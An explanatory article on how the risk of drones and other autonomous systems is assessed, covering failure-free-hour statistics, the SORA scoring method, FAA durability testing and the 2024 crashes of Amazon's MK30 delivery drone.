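# How the risks of drones and other autonomous systems are evaluated, and what the results establish

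## What it means to measure the risk of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to carry out a task, without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and some weapons. Measuring the risk of such a machine means estimating how often it will fail and how much harm the failures will do. Regulators use the estimate to decide whether the machine may operate, and within what limits.

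A drone that delivers small parcels across a town may fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), which means that its operator cannot watch it directly. It then needs a detect-and-avoid function, which detects other aircraft or obstacles and steers the drone clear of them. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a loss of power over a street. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. If the drone loses power once in 10,000 flight hours, and one such fall in a hundred kills somebody, the risk is one death per million flight hours. A parachute that prevented nine of every ten deaths would reduce the risk to one death per ten million flight hours. The risk that remains once every safety measure is in place is the residual risk. The aviation authority compares it with a target level of safety, which is the highest rate of accidents or deaths that it will accept.

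Risk estimates hold only for stated conditions. The conditions a drone is designed for, such as daylight, dry air and light wind over low houses, are its operational design domain. Within that domain, developers verify that the drone meets its written requirements, for example that it stays five metres from every tree and wall. They also validate it, which means checking that a drone that meets those requirements is fit for its real use. If the requirements leave out washing lines, the drone can pass verification and still hit one.

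Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar gap in a robot arm meant to catch debris in space. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits.

### Why autonomy is harder to assess than ordinary machinery

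The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, accepts exhaustive testing, in which engineers try everything a system does, for systems with few functions. For complex systems, it warns that engineers may be unable to determine all the states a system can be in, or may face more tests than anyone could run.

Autonomy makes this worse because the list of possible situations is endless. A town contains kites, cranes, dogs and children, in combinations that nobody has listed. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on trustworthy autonomous systems, adds that such environments change over time, sometimes abruptly, and may contain adversaries. Testers also cannot safely assume that a system will work in situations that fall between the ones they have tried. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based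 Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events, so success on two neighbouring inputs proves nothing about the one between them.

Learned components are hard to verify for a different reason. Most verification starts from a specification, often in the form described by Farrell and colleagues, in which the system guarantees that certain conditions will hold afterwards if certain others hold beforehand. A drone that recognises people with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, has no complete specification of that kind, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a person. Its developers have only the examples, and they hope the network generalises from them as the developers themselves would.

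The software also keeps changing, so a drone in service may not be running the version that was tested. Developers retrain networks and repair faults, and suppliers update parts of the system, sometimes with effects that the developers do not know about, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

### What failure-free hours show

Suppose the drone flies for T hours and nothing goes wrong. This is the best result a test can give, and a short calculation shows how much evidence of safety it provides.

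Let the drone fail at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Divide the test into a great many short moments, each with the same tiny chance of failure. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each, and as the moments shrink this product approaches

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT).

A high rate makes a clean test unlikely. To find the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

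λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

If a drone flies T hours without a failure, the 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. This is the highest rate still compatible with the test results at that level of confidence. After 1,000 failure-free hours the bound is 0.003 per hour, so a drone that fails every 333 hours on average could still have produced the result. Showing a rate below one per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, which would take a fleet of 100 drones, each flying ten hours a day, more than eight years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, and the fleet then needs about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim.

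Several fields use the rule to bound the rate of an event that has not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use 3/n as the upper bound on the risk of a complication, where n is the number of patients operated on without it. NASA (2023) applies the rule to electronic parts by pooling the hours of many copies. If 231 parts each run for 1,000 hours without failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 13 per million hours. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars with driving assistance or automation, uses the same formula to set how far a test car must drive without hazardous behaviour to pass.

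The probability that the true rate lies below 3/T depends on what the assessor believed before the test, so the bound alone does not establish a 95% chance that it does. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an assessor who starts with no opinion, a system that has run T hours without a failure has a T/(T + t) chance of surviving another t hours. By this formula, a drone that has flown 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million more.

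### What breaks the bound

The derivation relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice: the rate is constant, the hours are independent of one another, test conditions are like those of use, and the software stays the same.

Batteries age and propellers crack, so the rate may climb over a drone's life. It also varies within a flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that dangerous flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, and suggest counting failures per flight instead of per hour. The choice matters for a delivery drone because 1,000 hours of one-hour test flights include 1,000 landings, while 1,000 hours of ten-minute deliveries include 6,000.

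Independence means that the outcome of one hour doesn't help predict the outcome of the next. When a drone flies the same calm route every morning, its hours aren't independent, and the thousandth adds very little evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the independence assumption for a nuclear plant's protection system in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They found that it can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, because faulty software can be very likely to pass a long test.

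*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models the software a driverless car uses to classify situations as safe or unsafe. If the assessor has some doubt that successive results are independent, the confidence in the software that can be justified in the worst case rises with the first error-free results, then falls towards zero as more accumulate. This is because a long spell of easy conditions can produce a very long error-free run even when the software is bad.

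Littlewood and Strigini argue that software is reliable only relative to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert the reliability figure for one environment into the figure for another. A difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. Three million hours flown without incident over summer lawns would be weak evidence of how safely a drone flies among bare branches and in low sun in December. Applying the ISO formula to cars likewise requires test routes that cover the relevant hazardous situations, including those that nobody has identified yet.

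The last assumption, unchanged software, may be the hardest for a working company to keep. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do. Test evidence supports a claim only about the version that flew, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also stresses. On a strict reading, every update resets T to zero. The fleet of 100 drones, with a new release every 30 days, would collect 30,000 hours per version and could never show a rate below one failure per 10,000 hours. Statisticians have methods for carrying evidence across an update, but the assessor then needs reason to believe the update improved the software.

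All four depend on what counts as a failure. If the drone's safety monitor orders an emergency landing and the drone lands safely, the monitor may have prevented a crash, or the landing may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors of driverless cars deal with this problem by using recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The answer depends on which model the assessors use.

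### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation uses much lower rates than one per million hours. For large passenger aircraft, the FAA guidance limits a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to about one occurrence per billion flight hours.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each condition a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA says explicitly that this figure is not a target for accidents.

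Engineers calculate such a rate from the failure rates of parts, rather than by flying for three billion hours. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works for parts that wear out, but not for design mistakes, which every copy shares. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation requirement does not count software faults.

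Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the failure probability of life-critical software. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in ten billion hours on average. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one test unit. It would take 114 years with 10,000 units, and budgets rarely allow more than ten.

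Butler and Finelli then rule out two ways around the problem. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They tried this on a program from an earlier experiment. Its chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

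The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem did.

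The argument is sound, but narrower than its title suggests. It concerns systems that take in new data many times a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The argument also doesn't show whether a given program is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, though operators learned this from years of service. Other evidence, such as a careful design process, can shorten the test, but only for an assessor who already has good reason to trust the software. For example, an assessor who claims a typical life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed that figure before the test.

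### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A test can be designed to find failures or to estimate how often they occur, and a method that is good for one purpose may be useless for the other. Testers find failures by creating difficult conditions, such as gusts, glare or a bird in front of the camera. To estimate how often failures occur, they need a mix of ordinary flights that matches what customers will order. If a tester stages 1,000 near-collisions and the drone handles 990, the ten failures are very useful to its developers, but nobody can calculate a failure rate per flight hour from them without knowing how often such encounters happen where the drone will fly.

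Finding and fixing faults lowers the failure rate, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the debugging of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, it had run for 6,380 units of test time, and its expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the expected time was 1,054. Total test time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, because the faults that cause failures most often are found and fixed first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

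Developers of driverless cars face the same choice between staging difficult scenarios and accumulating ordinary miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares the two with statistical models and finds that neither is better in all circumstances.

In practice regulators and developers combine several kinds of assessment, many of which the US government groups under the name TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The main kinds settle different questions:

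| Assessment | Question |
|---|---|
| Scoring method | How much evidence should an operator supply before a given drone flight? |
| Flight test | Does the real aircraft cope with the conditions its testers chose? |
| Mathematical proof | Does a model of the system keep a stated property in every case the model covers? |
| Dataset test | How often does a learned component err on a fixed collection of examples? |
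| Simulation | Which situations make the system fail, and how likely are they in the simulated world? |
| Crash statistics | How often has the system been in crashes during real use, compared with human drivers? |
| Safety case | Does the evidence add up to a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use? |
| Weapons testing | Does the weapon, together with its crew, tell targets from friends in conditions like those of combat? |
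| Risk-management framework | Which risks should an organisation measure, and who is responsible for them? |

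## How SORA scores the risk of a drone flight

In the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a drone operator scores the harm that a planned flight could do, and the score determines how much safety evidence the aviation authority will want. The method covers flights too risky to go ahead without individual approval, but not risky enough to need the certification that airliners go through. JARUS (2024), an international group of aviation regulators, published version 2.5. Its working group also included staff from drone companies such as Wing, Zipline and Manna.

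The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in its Decision 2025/018/R. Under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), operators can use it for the risk assessment that EU law requires. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) set out its own adaptation, UK SORA, in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

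JARUS wants drones to be no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft are. On the ground, its target level of safety is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours where pilots look out for one another, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Both air targets come to one death per two million flight hours if each light aircraft carries five people and each airliner 500, according to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper in the files of Estonia's transport administration.

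### The ground risk class

The operator starts by describing the flight. Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines in a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is a multicopter three metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second, and it will fly beyond the pilot's sight.

The company marks out the space where it plans to fly. It surrounds this space with a contingency volume, in which the crew must recover a drone that has strayed, and a ground risk buffer, in which an out-of-control drone should come down. Under a simple rule, the buffer is as wide as the maximum height of the operation, so a drone that stays below 50 metres needs a 50-metre buffer.

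The drone's size, its top speed and the most crowded part of this footprint give the intrinsic ground risk class:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
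| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

Controlled ground is land that the operator keeps clear of bystanders. Drones of 250 grams or less that fly no faster than 25 metres per second are in class 1 everywhere. The inspection drone is in class 6.

JARUS counts the highest speed the designer allows, even if the drone will fly slower on the mission, so a three-metre drone capable of 40 metres per second belongs in the eight-metre column. The CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance*, dated 3 July 2026, relaxed this rule in the UK. Applicants can now lower the class by limiting the drone's speed mechanically or in software, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*.

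Mitigations lower the class further. An operator whose drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house can subtract one point for sheltering, or two with stronger evidence. Flying at times or places with fewer people around subtracts one or two points. Watching the ground during the flight, so that the drone passes over fewer people, subtracts one. A parachute, or anything else that softens the impact, subtracts one or two points. JARUS expects each point to correspond to a reduction in risk of about 90%. If the class is still above 7, the flight is outside SORA.

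Suppose that the inspection company claims one point for sheltering and one for a parachute. Its final ground risk class is 4.

### Air risk and the assurance level

The air risk class, a letter from a to d, reflects how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. JARUS assigns it from the altitude, the type of airspace, the distance to airports and whether the land below is urban or rural. ARC-a means that crewed aircraft hardly ever use the airspace. In the UK this can include the space within 50 feet (15 metres) of a power line, where it is too dangerous for most crewed aircraft to fly.

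An operator can argue for a lower air risk class (ARC) by restricting the time or place of the flight. Flying within the pilot's sight also lowers the class by one, though not to ARC-a. A drone that flies beyond the pilot's sight in any class above ARC-a needs a detect-and-avoid function to address the remaining risk, and the requirements for it get stricter from ARC-b to ARC-d.

The ground and air classes each set a minimum specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), on a scale from I to VI, and the higher minimum applies. Ground classes up to 2 require at least SAIL I, and the minimum then rises one level per class, from SAIL II for class 3 to SAIL VI for class 7. Air class a requires at least SAIL I, class b SAIL II, class c SAIL IV and class d SAIL VI.

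| Inspection flight | Intrinsic ground class | Final ground class | Air class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people per km², no mitigation | 6 | 6 | a | V |
| With sheltering | 6 | 5 | a | IV |
| With sheltering and a parachute | 6 | 4 | a | III |
| Both, but 5,100 people per km² | 7 | 5 | a | IV |
| Both, but 400 people per km² | 5 | 3 | a | II |
| Both, but away from the line in uncontrolled UK airspace | 6 | 4 | c | IV |

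The parachute lowers the flight from SAIL IV to SAIL III only near the line. In open airspace, the air risk alone requires SAIL IV, with or without a parachute. The population density figure matters most near a boundary. The flight stays at SAIL III at 4,900 people per square kilometre but needs SAIL IV at 5,100.

### Safety objectives and containment

Each SAIL comes with requirements on 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as crew training, maintenance, the radio link and the weather. JARUS grades the robustness of each as low, medium or high. The grade is the lower of two ratings, one for how well a measure reduces risk and one for assurance, meaning how well the operator has proved it. For low assurance, the operator declares that it has met the objective, and the authority may ask to see the evidence. For medium assurance, the operator supplies evidence, usually from tests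 or past flights. For high assurance, a competent third party, which may be the authority, checks the evidence.

At SAIL I, nine of the 17 objectives are optional and the other eight need only low robustness. At SAIL VI, all 17 need high robustness. SAIL III requires high robustness for operating procedures, medium for nine objectives and low for six. These six mostly concern the aircraft: the competence of its maker, the reliability of its design, the radio link, the pilot's controls and two protections against human error. At SAIL IV, all six rise to medium, and an airworthiness design standard applies for the first time. If the inspection company flies over a suburb with more than 5,000 people per square kilometre, it could therefore have to provide evidence for claims about the aircraft's design that it could otherwise just declare.

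The operator must also stop the drone from leaving its area. JARUS considers the surrounding land out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of five kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the inspection drone, this distance is 5.4 kilometres. The operator uses the average population density of this land instead of the highest, because a runaway drone could head in any direction.

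Containment requirements are stricter for flights at a lower SAIL, because their operators have provided less evidence that the drone will stay under control. If the land around the suburb averages between 5,000 and 50,000 people per square kilometre, with no crowd of more than 40,000 nearby, the inspection drone needs medium containment at SAIL II but only low containment at SAIL III. For low and medium containment, EASA accepts either a design in which no probable single failure could send the drone out of its area, or a chance of less than one in 1,000 per flight hour that the drone will leave it. For high containment, the limit is one in 10,000 per flight hour.

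An accident in July 2019, before the UK adopted SORA, shows what containment is meant to prevent. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* (2025), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reports that a pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram drone during a demonstration at Goodwood in West Sussex. The kill switch had no effect, and the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran out. It fell in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its designated area. Nobody was hurt.

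In the last step, the operator puts its claims and evidence into a single portfolio for the authority, which decides whether to authorise the flights.

### The casualty model behind the classes

The mathematics of ground risk is in Annex F of SORA. It estimates the expected number of deaths as a product of four quantities:

deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × people per square metre × square metres struck × chance that a person struck dies.

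EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* list the area that Annex F assumes a crashing drone will strike. The area is 8 square metres for a one-metre drone, 80 for a three-metre drone, 800 for an eight-metre drone and 80,000 for a 40-metre drone.

Setting deaths at the target level of safety, one per million flight hours, and solving for the first quantity gives the highest rate of loss of control that the flight can have. If ten times as many people live below, or the drone strikes ten times the area, the permitted rate falls to a tenth. Either change adds one point in the table of ground risk classes. The classes therefore form a logarithmic scale, and each mitigation point lowers the risk roughly tenfold.

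Each SAIL represents a permitted rate of loss of control. The Transpordiamet paper gives the assumed rate for SAIL II as under one loss of control per 100 flight hours. The rate falls by a factor of ten with each further level, to under one per 1,000 hours for SAIL III.

These numbers allow a rough check of the inspection flight. The suburb has 0.003 people per square metre, so a falling drone that strikes 80 square metres would hit 0.24 people on average. Suppose that everyone it hits would die without protection, and that sheltering and the parachute each cut deaths by a factor of ten. One loss of control then causes 0.0024 deaths on average. At one loss of control per thousand hours, that is 2.4 deaths per million flight hours, more than double the target. To meet the target, the drone could lose control at most once in about 2,400 hours.

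A scale with steps of ten cannot do much better than this, and pessimistic assumptions elsewhere may compensate. EASA explains that Annex F models the crash of a fixed-wing aircraft, which strikes a larger area than other kinds, so the figure is probably too high for a multicopter that drops steeply. However, in comments that EASA published with its replies, one reviewer objected that the model isn't always conservative, for instance when a drone lands normally in the wrong place, and suggested restricting the guidelines to certain SAILs. EASA accepted the comment in part and clarified its definitions.

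### Flight hours as evidence

Annex E of SORA lets operators rely on a functional test, in which the designer completes a long series of flights without a failure. In the EU the test must last at least 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. EASA does not consider the method feasible from SAIL IV upwards. In the UK, the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* sets 30,000 hours for SAIL IV.

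The hours come from a statistical rule that if no failures occur in T hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. EASA cites the Wikipedia article on this rule in a footnote. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the bound is one loss of control per thousand hours, which is the rate for SAIL III. Ten drones each flying ten hours a day would collect 3,000 hours in a month and 30,000 in ten months. SAIL VI would take three million hours by the same formula.

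EASA sets conditions that address some of the weaknesses of the bound. The test flights must represent the operator's real flights and include the limits of what the aircraft can do. They must also use the same procedures and crew training. The designer must confirm that any later change to the aircraft does not undermine the result. Parts that wear out receive a life limit based on the aircraft that has flown longest. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) also requires the designer to spread the test hours over several aircraft.

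Operators can also earn credit through flight experience. In EASA's example, a company with a SAIL II authorisation flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it may move to SAIL III and fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, if everything else stays the same. It must also show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or that it has dealt with any new ones.

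JARUS and the CAA define failure differently. JARUS counts a crash or an unplanned termination of the flight as a loss of control, even inside the planned area. The CAA also counts any automatic failsafe that activates. A drone whose failsafe triggered once in 300 hours, and worked, might pass the test under JARUS's definition and fail it under the CAA's.

### Assumed rates and declared evidence

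The functional test is optional. An operator can satisfy the safety objectives in other ways without measuring how often its drone loses control, and the regulator then infers the rate from the SAIL. JARUS says that the SAIL reflects a maximum rate of loss of control, but also that it "is not quantitative". JARUS describes the list of objectives as the collected experience of many experts. That is a reasonable basis for choosing them, but it does not show that a SAIL III operator who meets them will lose control less than once in a thousand hours.

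The CAA has acknowledged part of this problem. In guidance it was due to amend on 1 October 2026, it said it was working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind the target level of safety. In the meantime, an application that followed UK SORA "shall be assumed" to meet the target.

The evidence is thin at the lower levels. For low containment, EASA accepts a short written explanation from the designer with diagrams of how the system works, plus tests of the means and procedures for ending the flight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reports that even SAIL III drones operate under a declarative framework in the EU. British practice is stricter for the aircraft. Under the CAA's *OA applications at SAIL 3 and above*, a CAA-recognised assessment body examines the evidence from SAIL III upwards. But the July 2026 decision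 also made low containment declarative in the UK.

In version 2.5, air risk has no equivalent of the casualty model. Annex G, which is to give the theory behind the air risk classes, was still in preparation when JARUS published that version. The CAA calls its own flowchart "quantitative" but describes the resulting class as qualitative, and says that encounter rates are difficult to predict in a general model. The CAA's model leaves out collisions between drones. It is pessimistic in other respects, because it treats every collision with a crewed aircraft as catastrophic and gives no direct credit for the other pilot's ability to steer clear. Knowing that a flight is in ARC-c does not let an operator calculate how often the drone would hit an aircraft.

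### Population maps

The ground risk class depends on a population map, and the choice of map can change the result. Operators used to average the density along a route, according to *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* by Egis, a consultancy that works on drone standards. If a ten-kilometre flight crosses nine kilometres of farmland with 40 people per square kilometre and one kilometre of suburb with 4,000, the average is 436, which puts a three-metre drone in class 5. The suburb alone puts it in class 6. The objection to averaging in Annex F is that it suits passengers, who are exposed to the risk for the whole flight. Someone in the suburb is at risk only while the drone is near, and the time it spends over farmland doesn't reduce that risk. Version 2.5 therefore uses the highest density in the footprint.

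The highest density depends in turn on the size of the map's cells. For flights up to 152 metres high, JARUS suggests cells at least 200 metres wide. A drone that follows a power line may need a corridor only half that width, so one cell can cover both the empty strip under the line and the houses on either side. Del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, who all work in the drone industry, say in *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (2025) that the cells are poorly suited to very low flights such as inspections and crop work. JARUS lets operators correct a map with satellite images, site visits or local knowledge.

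A fixed population map also doesn't show temporary crowds. A field among small farms may have fewer than 50 people per square kilometre for most of the year, which puts a three-metre drone in class 4. During a medium-sized festival, British guidance would put the same field in the band for up to 50,000 people per square kilometre, which raises the drone to class 7.

Del Estal Herrero and colleagues also found that the classes generally rose from version 2.0 of SORA to version 2.5. For example, flying a multicopter less than a metre wide over the Retiro park in Madrid required SAIL II under the old version and requires SAIL IV under the new one, with the same allowance for mitigation. The new version uses explicit population figures, so its score may well be the better one, but a difference of two levels is large when each level represents a factor of ten.

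### The regulators' case for scoring

JARUS presents SORA as a way to make the evidence proportionate to the risk, so that operators and authorities spend their time where it matters most. Full aircraft certification, for example, could be excessive for a small drone that inspects power lines. A common method also places similar demands on companies with similar flights. JARUS describes its assumptions as "credible and conservative", warns against using the document as a checklist, and leaves authorities free to ask for more.

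This is a good defence of SORA as a way to sort applications. If every SAIL III drone lost control ten times as often as SORA assumes, a flight over a city would still rank as riskier than one over a forest and still require more evidence. But the SAIL III flights would kill ten times as many people as the model predicts. Only counts of flight hours and losses of control can show whether that is happening.

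The SAIL mark is a British certificate that lets operators reuse evidence about an aircraft. The CAA grants it to a particular configuration of a drone that meets technical requirements of UK SORA at a given SAIL. An operator who flies that configuration can then cite the mark, using a single sentence the CAA suggests, instead of providing separate evidence for each requirement the mark covers. In July 2026, the delivery company Manna received the first mark at SAIL III.

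Even with the mark, the operator needs an authorisation to fly that covers its crew, its procedures and the places where it will fly. The level also does not indicate how often the aircraft loses control, because a drone can qualify for SAIL III through either 3,000 failure-free hours or evidence about its design.

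## Flight testing and the crashes of Amazon's MK30 delivery drone

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify a drone's design mainly on the basis of flight tests. In its durability and reliability process, a company flies the drone for many hours in the conditions expected in service, and the design passes only if no serious failure occurs. The company can then receive a type certificate, which approves the model but doesn't authorise anyone to make deliveries with it.

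Amazon applied for a type certificate in 2017. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) set out the requirements Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone would have to meet to be certified. Amazon has since replaced the MK27-2 with the MK30, which has crashed on a test range and in customers' neighbourhoods, and has also hit a crane.

### What the test requires

The company first writes a concept of operations, which describes where, how and in what weather the drone will fly. The FAA uses it to decide how much testing the drone needs, so the criteria set no fixed number of hours. A drone doing farm work in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same aircraft delivering packages in a city.

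The flights must cover every phase of operation and the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature, distance and other factors, and the mix of routes must resemble the planned service. Other rules prevent the company from making the aircraft look better than it is. Once a drone has started the test, the company must report all its flights. The drone may receive only the maintenance its instructions prescribe, and its ground equipment may be no better than the minimum for service. If one pilot will supervise 20 drones in service, as Amazon proposed, one pilot must supervise 20 in the test.

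Four kinds of failure disqualify the drone: loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment, and an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Loss of control means an unintended departure from controlled flight, such as a spin. Loss of flight is broader: it means the drone cannot complete its flight as planned, through its planned landing. For example, a drone that flies into a crane has suffered a loss of flight even if its controls were working.

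One commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the FAA answered that none would. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the count automatically after a single failure if the company could find the cause and prove a fix. The FAA replied that it wanted companies to accumulate flight hours successfully and did not intend to make analysis part of the process. Requiring zero failures is consistent with the 3/T bound, which applies only to a test without failures.

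In separate tests, the company has to cause likely failures, such as the loss of a motor, GPS signal or radio link, and show that the drone stays under control and inside its area. It doesn't have to show that an emergency parachute works. The flight hours show only that carrying the parachute doesn't interfere with normal flight.

If the company wants approval for the drone's ability to detect and avoid aircraft and obstacles, it must also demonstrate that ability. The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to make this test compulsory. The FAA declined because there are several ways to reduce the risk of a collision, and instead required that the pilot be able to re-route the drone in flight. A drone that cannot detect a crane could therefore pass the whole test if there were no cranes in its path.

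### Why the FAA tests the whole aircraft

EASA suggested that the FAA require a structured development process for critical software. Two other commenters wanted the FAA to require DO-178C, the usual standard for software in crewed aircraft. The FAA declined both requests. It said evaluating the development process would be "more detailed than what the FAA intended", because the flight tests evaluate the drone as a whole rather than its individual components. Amazon still had to test any software that could affect safety, track changes and record defects. The FAA also declined to ask for the formal safety analysis that larger aircraft need, because the MK27-2 was smaller and less complex.

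A well-documented development process can still produce a drone that crashes, so there is a good case for flight testing. A flight test exercises the motors, sensors, software and radio together, and can expose a bad interaction between them that nobody thought to analyse.

Flight hours are evidence only about the version that flew. Evidence about the development process partly carries over to the next release if the same engineers apply the same checks, but nobody knows how to convert it into a failure rate. EASA noted that a long flight test would limit changes to the aircraft. The FAA answered that its ordinary rules on design changes would apply, and that it was still developing procedures for drones certified in this way. When the FAA issued the criteria, it had not settled how much of the flight evidence would still apply after a software update.

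### The MK30's own approvals

The 2022 criteria apply only to the MK27-2. The FAA stated that Amazon would have to submit a new application to use them for any other model. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* lists the drones for which it has issued such criteria. The list includes the MK27-2 but not the MK30, and its latest entry dates from February 2023.

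Amazon makes deliveries with the MK30 under an exemption and an operator's certificate, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026). The exemption, under section 44807 of the US transport code, lets the drone fly without meeting some aviation rules. The certificate, under Part 135 of the aviation regulations, lets Amazon carry goods for payment. An earlier exemption covered the older MK27 while Amazon worked towards certification. PaxEx.Aero quotes the FAA's warning that such exemptions were "not intended to replace the normal aircraft type certification process".

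Amazon reports that the MK30 flew 1,070 hours over more than 6,300 test flights, first on a tether, then in a cage and finally outdoors. Amazon calls 360 of those hours "FAA certification flights". In October 2024 the FAA approved the drone for deliveries beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) shows that the agency expected further durability and reliability flights with the MK30 at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon, almost a year after that approval.

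Amazon does not say how many failures occurred during the 360 hours of test flights. If there were none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be one per 120 hours, or roughly one in 700 flights, since the average test flight lasted about ten minutes. The true rate could have been far lower, but 360 hours is too little flying to show that.

### Two drones that cut their own power

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house on the Pendleton range and was flying back to land when, at 66 metres, it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that the cause was faulty readings from the drones' lidar, a sensor that estimates height by bouncing laser light off the ground. The readings indicated that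 the drones had already landed, so the software switched off the motors.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, filed the case as WPR25LA063. It gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to a copy of the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

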